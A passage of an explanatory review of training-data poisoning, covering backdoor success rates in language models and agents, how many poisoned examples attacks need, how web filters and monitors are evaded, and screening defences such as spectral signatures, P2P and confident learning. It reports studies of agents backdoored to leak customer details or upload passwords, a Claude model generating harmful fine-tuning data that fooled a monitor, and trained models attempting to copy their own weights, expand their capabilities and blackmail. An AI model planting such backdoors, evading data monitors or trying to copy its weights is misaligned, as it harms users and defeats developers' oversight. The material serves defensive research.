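| File path | 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| File path | 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| File path | 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Rare string | 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Clean training barely weakened the strongest backdoor, whose success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Hu and colleagues suggest that later chat training overwrites the habits of replying that a model learns from demonstrations, but that nothing in the clean data contradicts the beliefs it learns from statements. A false statement in a technical note is also much harder to notice when screening web text than a chat log containing an attack.

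Success rates varied widely between runs. For the 1.7B model with the file-path trigger, three runs that differed only in their random seed ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Success with the rare string also varied between prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, at least one of 32 tries would succeed for 1 − 0.982³² = 44% of prompts. The actual figure was only 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated on a small share of prompts, and an attacker would gain little by repeating a prompt that keeps failing.

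The test prompts probably explain part of the gap between the two triggers. Prompts with a file path asked the model to set something up, and downloading a script is a natural answer to that. The researchers tested the rare string on unrelated tasks and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The checks for false triggers found the payload in at most 0.06% of replies, but they didn't include setup requests with the company's name removed. A model that had learned to run the attacker's script for setup requests in general could therefore have passed these checks.

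The attack rarely worked with less poison. At 0.0005% of the text (500,000 tokens, or 2,500 documents), the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, in a single run of the 4B model. With 250 documents, the attack failed in every run at all three model sizes. Hu's documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as 250 of those used by Souly and colleagues. The failure with 250 documents therefore does not necessarily contradict Souly's result. But the agent backdoor barely worked even when the amount of poisoned text was about equal, so a harder payload that must also survive clean training seems to need far more poison.

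These experiments can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share matters more, because in a corpus fixed at 100 billion tokens, halving one also halves the other. Hu and colleagues varied the corpus size in some extra runs, but they changed the model size at the same time. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare string succeeded on 0.6% of prompts for the 0.6B model, 20.8% for the 1.7B model and 0.8% for the 4B model. Each figure comes from one run, and no simple rule about number or share fits all three.

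### Three ways to corrupt an agent

Fine-tuning an agent usually requires traces, records of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) attacked this process at three points. They used the benchmarks τ-Bench, in which an agent serves customers by calling software tools, and WebArena, in which it uses websites. Each attack was designed to make the agent send private information about the user or the task to the attacker.

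In the first attack, a hostile supplier hides poisoned traces in the fine-tuning data. On τ-Bench, adding 100 poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 97.1%. The threshold was sharp, as 80 traces gave only 1.0% and 40 had no effect. On WebArena, 454 poisoned traces among 45,000 gave a success rate of 99.1%.

In the second attack, the victim takes a base model that already has the backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean data. After up to 5,000 clean examples, the backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench. On WebArena it worked every time, even though the clean data came from the same collection the researchers had earlier poisoned.

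The third attack poisons the dataset indirectly. Developers often let a strong "teacher" agent explore websites and tools, record its actions, and train a cheaper "student" on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in web pages and in the output of a tool. When the teacher followed them, its mistake entered the training data as an example of good work. On WebArena, two language models also checked the quality of the recordings, and 1,242 poisoned examples passed.

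| Benchmark | Poisoned share of traces | Student obeyed the hidden instruction before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench | 5% | 17% | 100% |
| WebArena | 2.3% | 41% | 91.7% |

The trigger here is the hidden instruction, so the attacker has to include it in the student's input again. The result is arguably closer to a greatly increased vulnerability to one prompt injection than to a secret backdoor. Still, the team would have little reason to suspect its data, because training on it raised the share of τ-Bench tasks the student completed from 22.6% to 43.8%.

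Meaningful triggers were easier to teach than random ones. When 5% of the WebArena data was poisoned, a trigger written in natural language succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random string of similar length. This agrees with Hu and colleagues' results for file paths and rare symbols, and suggests that some of the difference they found between the two is real.

### Count or share?

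Other fine-tuning experiments have found thresholds. In *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025), each planted example paired a harmful request containing a trigger with a harmless reply, a single word of agreement. About 50 of these examples were enough to make Llama models answer such requests, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 10,000. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes a fixed-trigger backdoor that began to work somewhere between 640 and 832 examples. The table also includes the threshold that Pallakonda and colleagues found for SilentCall.

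| Experiment | Payload | Little or no effect | Worked well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | Below a few dozen | About 50 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Leaking a customer's details | 80 | 100 |
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Uploading passwords and keys | Below 750 | About 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, 4B model | Running the attacker's script, after clean training | 2,500 | About 500,000, with the file-path trigger |

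The number of planted examples an attack needs can therefore stay nearly constant as a dataset grows, but it differs enormously between attacks. The figure of 250 documents comes from one payload and one kind of document, so a team shouldn't use it as a general safety limit.

Adding clean data can strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Extra training on the poisoned lists alone didn't have this effect, and using 20 times as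 many of them produced at most 4.0% German answers.

A simple version of their explanation treats the German habit as a sum, in which a is the part the model attributes to the task and b the part it attributes to the name:

habit = a × (the task is a number list) + b × (the user is Michael)

In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so any weights a (on the task) and b (on the name) that add up to 1 fit equally well. Clarke and colleagues propose that training then puts most of the weight on the task, and the habit doesn't carry over to ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the habit, so fitting both sets requires a to be 0 and b to be 1. A hostile publisher can plant a backdoor with matched pairs in the same way, except that here the victim supplies the clean half.

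A backdoor needs a certain number of poisoned examples as well as enough clean ones to isolate the trigger. In a similar experiment with Gemma-3-4b, 600 poisoned examples diluted with clean ones gave a success rate of 77.3%, while 100 in a dataset of the same total size gave 7.7%. This is consistent with Souly's results, because those models always had plenty of clean text for contrast. A team that tests a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone may therefore see nothing wrong, then create the backdoor by mixing in its own data.

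Share does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models with and without corrupted text and compared their perplexity on clean text. They found approximately

Δ ≈ Cεᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Under this rule, diluting the poison always reduces the damage. A backdoor escapes the rule because clean text rarely contains the trigger, so most of the added data gives the model no reason to unlearn it.

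### Do filters and deduplication stop it?

Before training on web pages, developers extract the text, remove duplicates and discard pages that look like spam or nonsense, so an attacker who posts something online can't be sure any of it will survive. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted website comments would survive. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced real comments with planted ones on their own copies, and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

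| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page survives the filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

Deduplication made no difference, probably because it compared whole pages and the same comment appears on pages that are otherwise different. At a success rate of 0.13%, getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take about 190,000 attempts, which an attacker could make by automating the posting. Graf and colleagues estimate that it would take 100,000 to 1 million.

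That estimate probably understates the work involved. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain far less poisoned text than 250 of those documents. Planting the about 500,000 documents needed for Hu's agent backdoor at full strength would take nearly 400 million attempts by this route. The estimate also rests on a simulation of one set of filters, and some sites have bot protections that the researchers couldn't see in the saved pages.

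Other kinds of processing help more. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf's tests, this removed poison meant to make models produce gibberish, which had needed only 250 documents to work in Souly's experiments. But about two-thirds of false claims written in natural language survived the rewriting, and these resemble the statements that worked best for Hu and colleagues. Poison placed in advertisements failed completely because the text extracted from the pages didn't include the ads.

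Later training also weakened the effect of Graf's poison. When 0.1% of the tokens favoured one company over another, a model with 1.3 billion weights preferred that company 19.0 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas in Hu's experiments larger models had stronger backdoors. The two studies used the same share of poison but very different payloads, and neither study explains why their results differ.

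Filters for web text offer little protection to a team that fine-tunes on a small public dataset, because they may never have been run on it. An attacker needs only dozens or hundreds of examples to poison such a dataset and can submit them directly. Boisvert and colleagues tested four safety models as filters on their poisoned traces. The most successful caught 69.3% of the WebArena examples but missed more than 370. In their earlier tests, 225 had been enough to create a backdoor.

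### Looking for poison in real datasets

There is little evidence of poisoning outside research. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one in CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned images. The domain belonged to a company that resells domain names, and it returned an advertisement for every request. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M.

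The second search was far from complete, because the researchers examined only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images. By August 2022, 183 million of LAION's 408 million images differed from the originals, presumably nearly all for innocent reasons, so an attacker who needed to change 1,000 could easily have gone unnoticed. The search also covered only expired domains, so it could not have found poisoning through contributed examples, Wikipedia edits or comments.

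The malicious dataset that attackers used to break into Hugging Face in July 2026 was aimed at the computers that processed the data, not at models trained on it.

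## Screening a dataset for planted examples

People can read a dataset, which makes it easier to inspect than a model's weights. A team can search, sort and prune it before training on it. But each screening method assumes something about what planted examples look like, and an attacker can try to make that assumption false.

### Reading, rules and repeated strings

Reading a random sample assumes that a reader would recognise a planted example on sight. Even then, a small sample gives weak assurance. If a share p of the examples is planted, the chance that a sample of k examples contains none of them is

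(1 − p)ᵏ

If 0.3% of a dataset's examples are planted, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing none of them. A team that reads 1,000 random examples from a dataset of 100,000 and finds none planted can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 300 are. But Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 planted examples to make an agent leak a customer's details.

Rule-based filters can check the whole dataset for duplicates, invisible characters, unfamiliar web addresses or shell commands. They work when the payload is visible in the data and somebody thought of it beforehand. A rule that flags uploads of environment variables would have found SilentCall's poisoned conversations, but few teams would have written that rule.

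A search for repeated strings requires less foresight. The team counts every short phrase and checks whether it tends to occur with an unusual reply. One measure is

lift = P(reply | phrase) / P(reply)

Suppose a phrase occurs in 300 of 100,000 examples, and 280 of those have the same reply, which appears in 400 examples overall. The reply follows the phrase 93.3% of the time but makes up 0.4% of the data, so the lift, the ratio of the two, is 233. Harmless phrases can also score highly, as "translate into French" does with French replies, so a person has to look through the top of the list. The search fails if the trigger is something other than a fixed string, such as the emotional tone that Liu and colleagues used.

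In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested two older defences that look for suspicious words. Onion uses a language model to find and delete words that seem out of place. BKI finds words with an unusually strong influence on a trained classifier and discards the training examples that contain them. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

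| Trigger | No defence | Onion | BKI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100% | 25.8% | 99.8% |
| A fixed sentence | 100% | 94.2% | 62.7% |
| A type of sentence structure | 99.8% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| Several parts that must occur together | 100% | 22.8% | 17.2% |

Onion helps against triggers that are odd words but hardly at all against triggers that are fluent sentences. BKI works inconsistently, and when the trigger was a fixed sentence, it cut the classifier's accuracy on clean reviews from 95.8% to 60.0%, where guessing would get about 50%.

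### Review by a language model

A language model can screen examples by meaning, so it can flag a harmful reply that contains no suspicious string, provided the harm is visible within that single example. Boisvert and colleagues tried four safety models on their poisoned web-browsing traces, and the best one caught 69.3% of them.

A partial filter mostly raises the attacker's costs. If it catches a share r of planted examples, an attacker who needs N of them to survive has to plant

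N / (1 − r)

With N = 100 and r = 69.3%, that is about 326. Someone who generates examples with a program can easily produce the 226 extra examples, though they would be more noticeable in a dataset of 1,000 than in one of 100,000. The formula also treats r as fixed, but an attacker who can run the same filter can look for examples that it misses.

### Outliers inside a model

Other tests examine a model's representations of the data, which are the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network produces when it processes an example. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a network trained on poisoned data learns to treat the trigger as a strong clue to the label, so in the later layers the representations of planted examples should differ from those of clean examples with the same label.

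The team first trains a model on the suspect dataset. For each label, it collects the representation R(xᵢ) of every example and calculates their mean, R̄. It then finds v, the direction in which the representations vary most, and gives each example a spectral score:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

Suppose 95 clean examples lie at 0 along this direction and five planted ones lie at 10. The mean is 0.5, so the clean examples score 0.25 and the planted ones 90.25. The team deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains a new model from scratch. The team has to guess the largest number of planted examples a label might contain, because the method deletes 1.5 times that number.

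Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 small training photographs in each of ten categories. They gave some images a small mark and a wrong label, then added them to one category.

| Planted images | Attack success rate before | Planted images left | Attack success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 planes labelled as birds | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% |
| 500 planes labelled as birds | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% |
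| 250 cars labelled as cats | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% |
| 250 cats labelled as horses | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% |

The method missed the most planted images where the backdoor was weakest, presumably because the network had learned less about the trigger. Accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92–93%. The same calculation on the raw images did not work, which suggests that the network has to amplify the trigger first.

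The method also deletes a lot of good data. A team that doesn't know which category to suspect has to prune all ten. If it allows for 250 planted images in each, it deletes 3,750 images, of which at most 250 are planted, a false positive rate of at least 7%.

Tran and colleagues proved that this kind of test can separate the two groups if their means are far enough apart:

‖μ_clean − μ_planted‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

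Here ε is the planted share, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition requires the means to be about 11σ apart at a planted share of 5%, and about 77σ apart at 0.1%. The test can succeed with smaller gaps, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, large datasets favour the attacker. Extra clean data makes planted examples harder to separate, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that it does little to weaken the backdoor.

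An attacker can also keep the two groups close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned images with plausible labels and no visible trigger. The experimenters specified which category the defence should examine. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the defence could flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images for most of the category pairs tested, and almost half in its best case.

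Activation clustering uses the same representations but sorts those for each label into two groups and treats a small, clearly separate group as suspicious. A clean category can also split in two, for instance if it combines cats and dogs as "pets". Tran and colleagues tested spectral scores on that combination and still removed every planted image from the pets category.

Both methods use labels to determine which examples to compare. A dataset of open-ended conversations has no natural categories, so the team has to choose a grouping, and a poor one could mix the planted examples with very different clean ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral scores to models that process code, and notes that existing attacks succeeded 100% of the time with 1% of the data poisoned.

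### From a bad output back to the data

If a model has already produced something suspicious, a team can look for the training examples responsible. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, and g(z′) the gradient on the bad output z′. One small training step of size η on z changes the loss on z′ by about

−η g(z) · g(z′)

A large positive product means that training on z made the bad output more likely. Influence functions refine this estimate by accounting for the shape of the loss around the trained weights. The team then reads the examples with the highest scores.

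Influence functions require a bad output to start from. Tran and colleagues point out that the method doesn't directly apply to backdoors, because a backdoored model makes no unusual mistakes on typical test examples. It is more useful after an incident, for instance when a monitor has detected an agent uploading passwords and the team wants to know which dataset the agent learned this from.

Searching the data by meaning, or semantic search, is a simpler way to investigate. The AI company Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three discovered the objective, using techniques that included analysis of the training data. Automated auditors later attempted the same task, and *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* identifies semantic search of the training data as one of the tools that were key to succeeding. In both cases the investigators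 had the model as well as the data, so a team checking a dataset before training would have less evidence to work with.

### When the examples look harmless

Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that one model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the set-up described by *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the experimenters told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. After they fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers, it sometimes showed a preference for cats too. A reader or filter looking for cats in the numbers would find none. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in Qwen2.5-7B.

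The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from θ₀, and the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. For a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a matrix that records how each output responds to each weight. A small step of training the student to copy that output changes its weights by

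Δ = ηJᵀJδ

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

δ · Δ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even with the same J, the formula doesn't give the distance the student moves, so the trait may be too weak to notice.

Experiments have found other limits. Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from a teacher without it. Clarke and colleagues found no transfer through number lists when they trained an adapter with plain gradient descent instead of an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight. They also saw the effect when they trained all of the weights of Gemma-3-4b, although the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to adapters.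 In most of those runs the effect disappeared as training continued, so adapters may do more to preserve it than to cause it.

Teams rarely train on number lists, but they often use models to generate creative writing and code. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) extends the attack to both and reports that the data bypassed safety filters. If a team knows which model wrote the examples, it can reduce this risk by fine-tuning a model from an unrelated family, though a dishonest publisher can lie about which model it used.

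Switching model families does not protect against other kinds of innocent-looking data. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer requests for the name of a bird. When the user was called Michael, the training answer was an outdated name from an 1838 book, and for other users it was a current name. All the answers were real bird names, and no teacher model wrote them. After training on 600 outdated answers and 20,000 current ones, the model adopted a 19th-century persona in 71.9% of its replies to Michael on general questions.

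Honest developers also have trouble filtering out unwanted traits. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits that Google's Gemini had picked up from fine-tuning data written by another model. These included blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these two traits, but deleting the prompts and their answers did not. If a team suspects a dataset's answers but needs its questions, having a different model rewrite the answers may work better than deleting the worst ones.

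### Data written to pass a screen

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a Claude model could get harmful fine-tuning examples past a screen. The examples had to make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its developers don't want. They also had to pass a monitor similar to one that Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude met both requirements when given enough attempts.

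*Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) describes a safety bypass that succeeded in every run and produced nine different datasets. Models trained on some of the data tried to expand their own capabilities and drafted exemptions from compliance rules, and a few tried to copy their own weights. The results held for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

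The test behind the 100% rate deliberately favoured the attacker. Every search eventually found something that passed the monitor, but the rate doesn't measure the share of attempts that the monitor caught. Anthropic also has other defences, and it never deployed the misaligned models. But a team that screens data with a public safety model gives attackers much the same advantage, since anyone can download the model and test examples against it in private.

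### Clean data as a remedy

A team that can't find the planted examples could try to dilute them with clean data. The quarter of clean data in Schrodi's experiment suggests that this can work, but the German number-list experiment showed that it can also have the opposite effect.

The trigger probably explains the difference. Clean examples help a model learn a backdoor by isolating its trigger, in that case the name Michael. If nothing distinguishes the planted examples, clean ones contradict the trait instead. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried, from above 90% in some of them.

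They summarise the effect with a simple regression model, in which the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

The dataset has nₚ planted examples and n꜀ clean ones, and q is how closely the clean task matches the planted one, from 0 to 1. The constants represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task (a) and to the trigger (c). With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 3% when there are 5,000 planted examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76%, while adding the same number of unrelated clean examples leaves it at 3%.

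A classifier of handwritten digits behaved in a similar way. The experimenters put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them as 7. The trained network classified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised the rate to 60.5%, but adding the same number of images of other digits lowered it to 6.2%.

Unrelated data is therefore safer for dilution, but teams usually mix datasets because they cover the same task. Unrelated data also doesn't reliably undo the harm when matching data is present. When the experimenters replaced half of the clean number lists with general instructions, German answers fell from 33.6% to either 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the replies. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as unusual templates or tags, before combining datasets, but they haven't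 tested this.

### A harmless trigger added during fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues' own defence, P2P (Poison-to-Poison), leaves the planted examples in the dataset and trains a second, harmless backdoor alongside them. Suppose a classifier uses 0 for negative reviews and 1 for positive ones. The team copies some of the examples, adds its own phrase to each copy, and changes label 0 to 2 and label 1 to 3. It then fine-tunes the model on the originals and the copies. In use, the software adds the team's phrase to every input and accepts only the answers 2 and 3. The planted examples trained the model to answer 0 when the attacker's trigger appears, but the software no longer accepts 0. For tasks with written answers, the team adds a fixed prefix to the reply instead of changing a label.

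The table gives the range of results across six attacks for Llama-3.1-8B, and across five for Qwen-3 on the mathematics task. Planted examples made up 2% of the data, except in the attack based on sentence structure, where they made up 5%.

| Task | Model | Attack success rate without P2P | With P2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8–100% | 4.1–10.7% |
| Product reviews | Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3–100% | 6.5–19.7% |
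| News topics | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1–99.1% | 0–1.9% |
| Mathematics | Qwen-3 | 90.7–94.3% | 0–0.8% |

Accuracy on clean inputs stayed within about three and a half percentage points of the undefended model's and sometimes improved. Some of the remaining attacks counted as successful are probably ordinary mistakes, because a classifier with 92% accuracy sometimes gives the attacker's answer by accident. P2P did little harm on a clean film-review dataset, so a team could use P2P even without evidence of poisoning.

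These payloads were simple, either a chosen category or the answer 0.1 to a mathematics problem. An extra tool call in a long conversation is a harder test, because the model can still add a command after a fixed prefix. P2P also works only while the software adds the team's phrase. The model has still trained on the planted examples, so someone who reuses its weights without the phrase may get the original backdoor. Zhao and colleagues add that the examples the team copies could be a security risk.

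### How much a passed screen should change a team's mind

Suppose that one in 100 datasets of a certain kind contains a working backdoor, and that a screen catches 70% of those while wrongly rejecting 5% of clean datasets. Among the datasets that pass, the poisoned share is

(0.01 × 0.30) / (0.01 × 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.95) = 0.3%

The screen has cut the risk to about a third of its starting level. If the attackers tested their data against the screen until it passed, the screen catches none of it, and about 1% of the datasets that pass are still poisoned. Nobody has measured what share of public datasets is poisoned, so a team can't calculate its actual risk this way, but the example shows that the value of a pass depends almost entirely on the detection rate.

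A team can estimate how often its screen catches known kinds of attack by adding harmless test examples to a private copy of the dataset and counting how many the screen finds. If it finds 190 of 200 examples with a repeated phrase but only 20 of 200 with a repeated tone, a pass is good evidence against crude poisoning by phrase and almost no evidence against poisoning by tone. A pass is even weaker evidence against traits like those in the number lists, because a single example may contain nothing to find. The result also no longer applies once the team mixes in other data.

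## Wrong labels in public datasets

A team that screens a dataset for planted examples will also find ordinary label errors. These can teach a model something false, and in a test set they can make a better model score lower than a worse one.

### How labels go wrong

Rushed review is one cause of wrong labels. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions that AI companies use to compare models. The experts who reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and didn't have to check the answers fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

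Ambiguous categories cause errors even when annotators are careful. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has two categories with the same name, "maillot". Many of its photographs show objects from several categories, but each photograph has only one label.

Automatic labelling saves money but can produce wrong labels. QuickDraw is a collection of 50 million doodles from an online game. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) explains that each doodle's label is the word the game told the player to draw, whether or not the player managed to draw it. Software that extracts questions from documents makes different mistakes. Human checkers working on *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese finance exams, found that the software had mistaken a list of statements inside a question for the answer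 options.

Datasets also copy errors from their sources. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which collected questions from statistics exams, found two wrong answers in the official key to a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions.

Finally, an attacker can change labels on purpose, which is called label flipping. The examples themselves stay genuine and need no trigger. (Attackers can also plant poisoned examples whose labels look correct.)

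### What each kind of error does to a model

Random errors do the least harm. Suppose a dataset has two categories, and each label has a probability e of being flipped by accident. If an input belongs to category 1 with probability p, its recorded label is 1 with probability

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 10% of labels are flipped, a true probability of 90% becomes 82%. As long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, any probability above 50% stays above 50%, so a model trained on enough data still chooses the right category, but with less confidence. A model trained on little data may memorise the mistakes instead.

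Systematic labeling errors follow a pattern, as when annotators label most leopards as jaguars. More data with the same errors doesn't help, because the model learns the pattern, and testing on examples held back from the same dataset doesn't reveal the mistake.

Attackers concentrate wrong labels where they serve the attack. Suppose a dataset of 20,000 product reviews includes 200 about one brand, of which 150 are negative. An attacker who relabels those 150 as positive changes 0.75% of the dataset's labels and hardly affects a model's overall accuracy, but the model may learn to classify almost any comment about that brand as positive.

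### Finding likely errors with confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find label errors without knowing any of the true labels. The method flags entries where a model trained on the dataset gives a high probability to a different label, and it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

The team first needs out-of-sample probabilities, which are predictions for entries the model did not train on. A model that trained on an entry might have memorised its wrong label. To get these predictions, the team can split the dataset into four parts, train on three, predict the fourth, and repeat until every entry has a prediction.

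Suppose the dataset contains ten messages from patients, which annotators have labelled as urgent or routine. (A real dataset would need many more.)

| Entry | Given label | Probability of urgent | Probability of routine | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Urgent | 0.95 | 0.05 | Urgent |
| 2 | Urgent | 0.90 | 0.10 | Urgent |
| 3 | Urgent | 0.85 | 0.15 | Urgent |
| 4 | Urgent | 0.45 | 0.55 | No verdict |
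| 5 | Urgent | 0.35 | 0.65 | Routine |
| 6 | Routine | 0.18 | 0.82 | Routine |
| 7 | Routine | 0.26 | 0.74 | Routine |
| 8 | Routine | 0.32 | 0.68 | Routine |
| 9 | Routine | 0.44 | 0.56 | No verdict |
| 10 | Routine | 0.80 | 0.20 | Urgent |

The likely labels in the last column come from a threshold for each category. The threshold is the average probability that the model gives the category among entries that carry its label:

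urgent: (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.45 + 0.35) / 5 = 0.70

routine: (0.82 + 0.74 + 0.68 + 0.56 + 0.20) / 5 = 0.60

An entry is likely urgent if its probability of being urgent is at least 0.70, and likely routine if its probability of being routine is at least 0.60. If an entry passes more than one threshold, the method chooses the most probable category. Separate thresholds help because models often assign higher probabilities to some categories than to others. The model rates entry 4 as more likely routine than urgent, but its probability of being routine is lower than usual for routine messages, so the method does not classify it.

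The team then counts the given labels against the likely ones.

| Given label | Likely urgent | Likely routine |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 3 | 1 |
| Routine | 1 | 3 |

The 1s are suspected errors. Each row covers only four of the five entries with that label, so the method multiplies the row's counts by 5/4. The scaled 1s add up to an estimated 2.5 wrong labels among the ten entries, or 25%.

Finally, the team ranks entries for review by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other category, lowest first. Entry 10 comes first at 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, followed by entry 5 at −0.30 and entry 4 at −0.10. A person checks the entries in that order until time or money runs out.

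Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. Two of the conditions are that the chance of a mistake depends only on an entry's true category, and that the model's probabilities are accurate enough to fall on the correct side of each threshold. The attacker who relabelled one brand's negative reviews broke the first condition, because those reviews were far more likely to be mislabelled than other negative reviews.

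### Ten well-known test sets

In a 2021 study, Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to find suspected label errors in ten of the most cited datasets in machine learning. They showed these to workers on Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of five workers agreed with it. They checked only a sample of the suspected errors in QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews.

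| Dataset | Where the labels came from | Suspected errors that workers confirmed | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | The digits writers were asked to copy | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | Web search, then human checks | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | Web search, then human checks | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (images) | Web search, then human checks | 19% | 1.54% |
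| ImageNet (images) | Web search, then crowd workers | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | The word given to the player | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (online posts) | The newsgroup of the post | 88% | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | The reviewer's score | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | The reviewer's star rating | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | Votes by three listeners | 90% | 1.35% |

The average label error rate was 3.3%. Only about half of the flagged labels were actually wrong, and on CIFAR-10 only one in five was, so deleting every flagged entry would discard a lot of good data. But the method made human review affordable, and all the Mechanical Turk work cost $1,623.

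These rates are lower limits because workers saw only the entries the method had flagged. The researchers later had experts examine a sample of ImageNet pictures that included unflagged ones. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds on each picture, compared with five seconds for the crowd workers. They judged 16% of the unflagged labels wrong, which raised the estimate for ImageNet from about 6% to about 20%. Much of that increase depends on what counts as an error. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures clearly belonged in the model's alternative category, while 9.1% fitted both categories.

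### When wrong labels change a ranking

In the study, correcting the labels across the whole ImageNet test left the order of 34 models essentially unchanged. The ranking reversed when the researchers looked only at the 1,428 pictures whose labels they could clearly correct. On those pictures, NASNet, a large model, came first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the annotators' habitual mistakes. They calculated that ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 overall if the share of pictures with correctable labels rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

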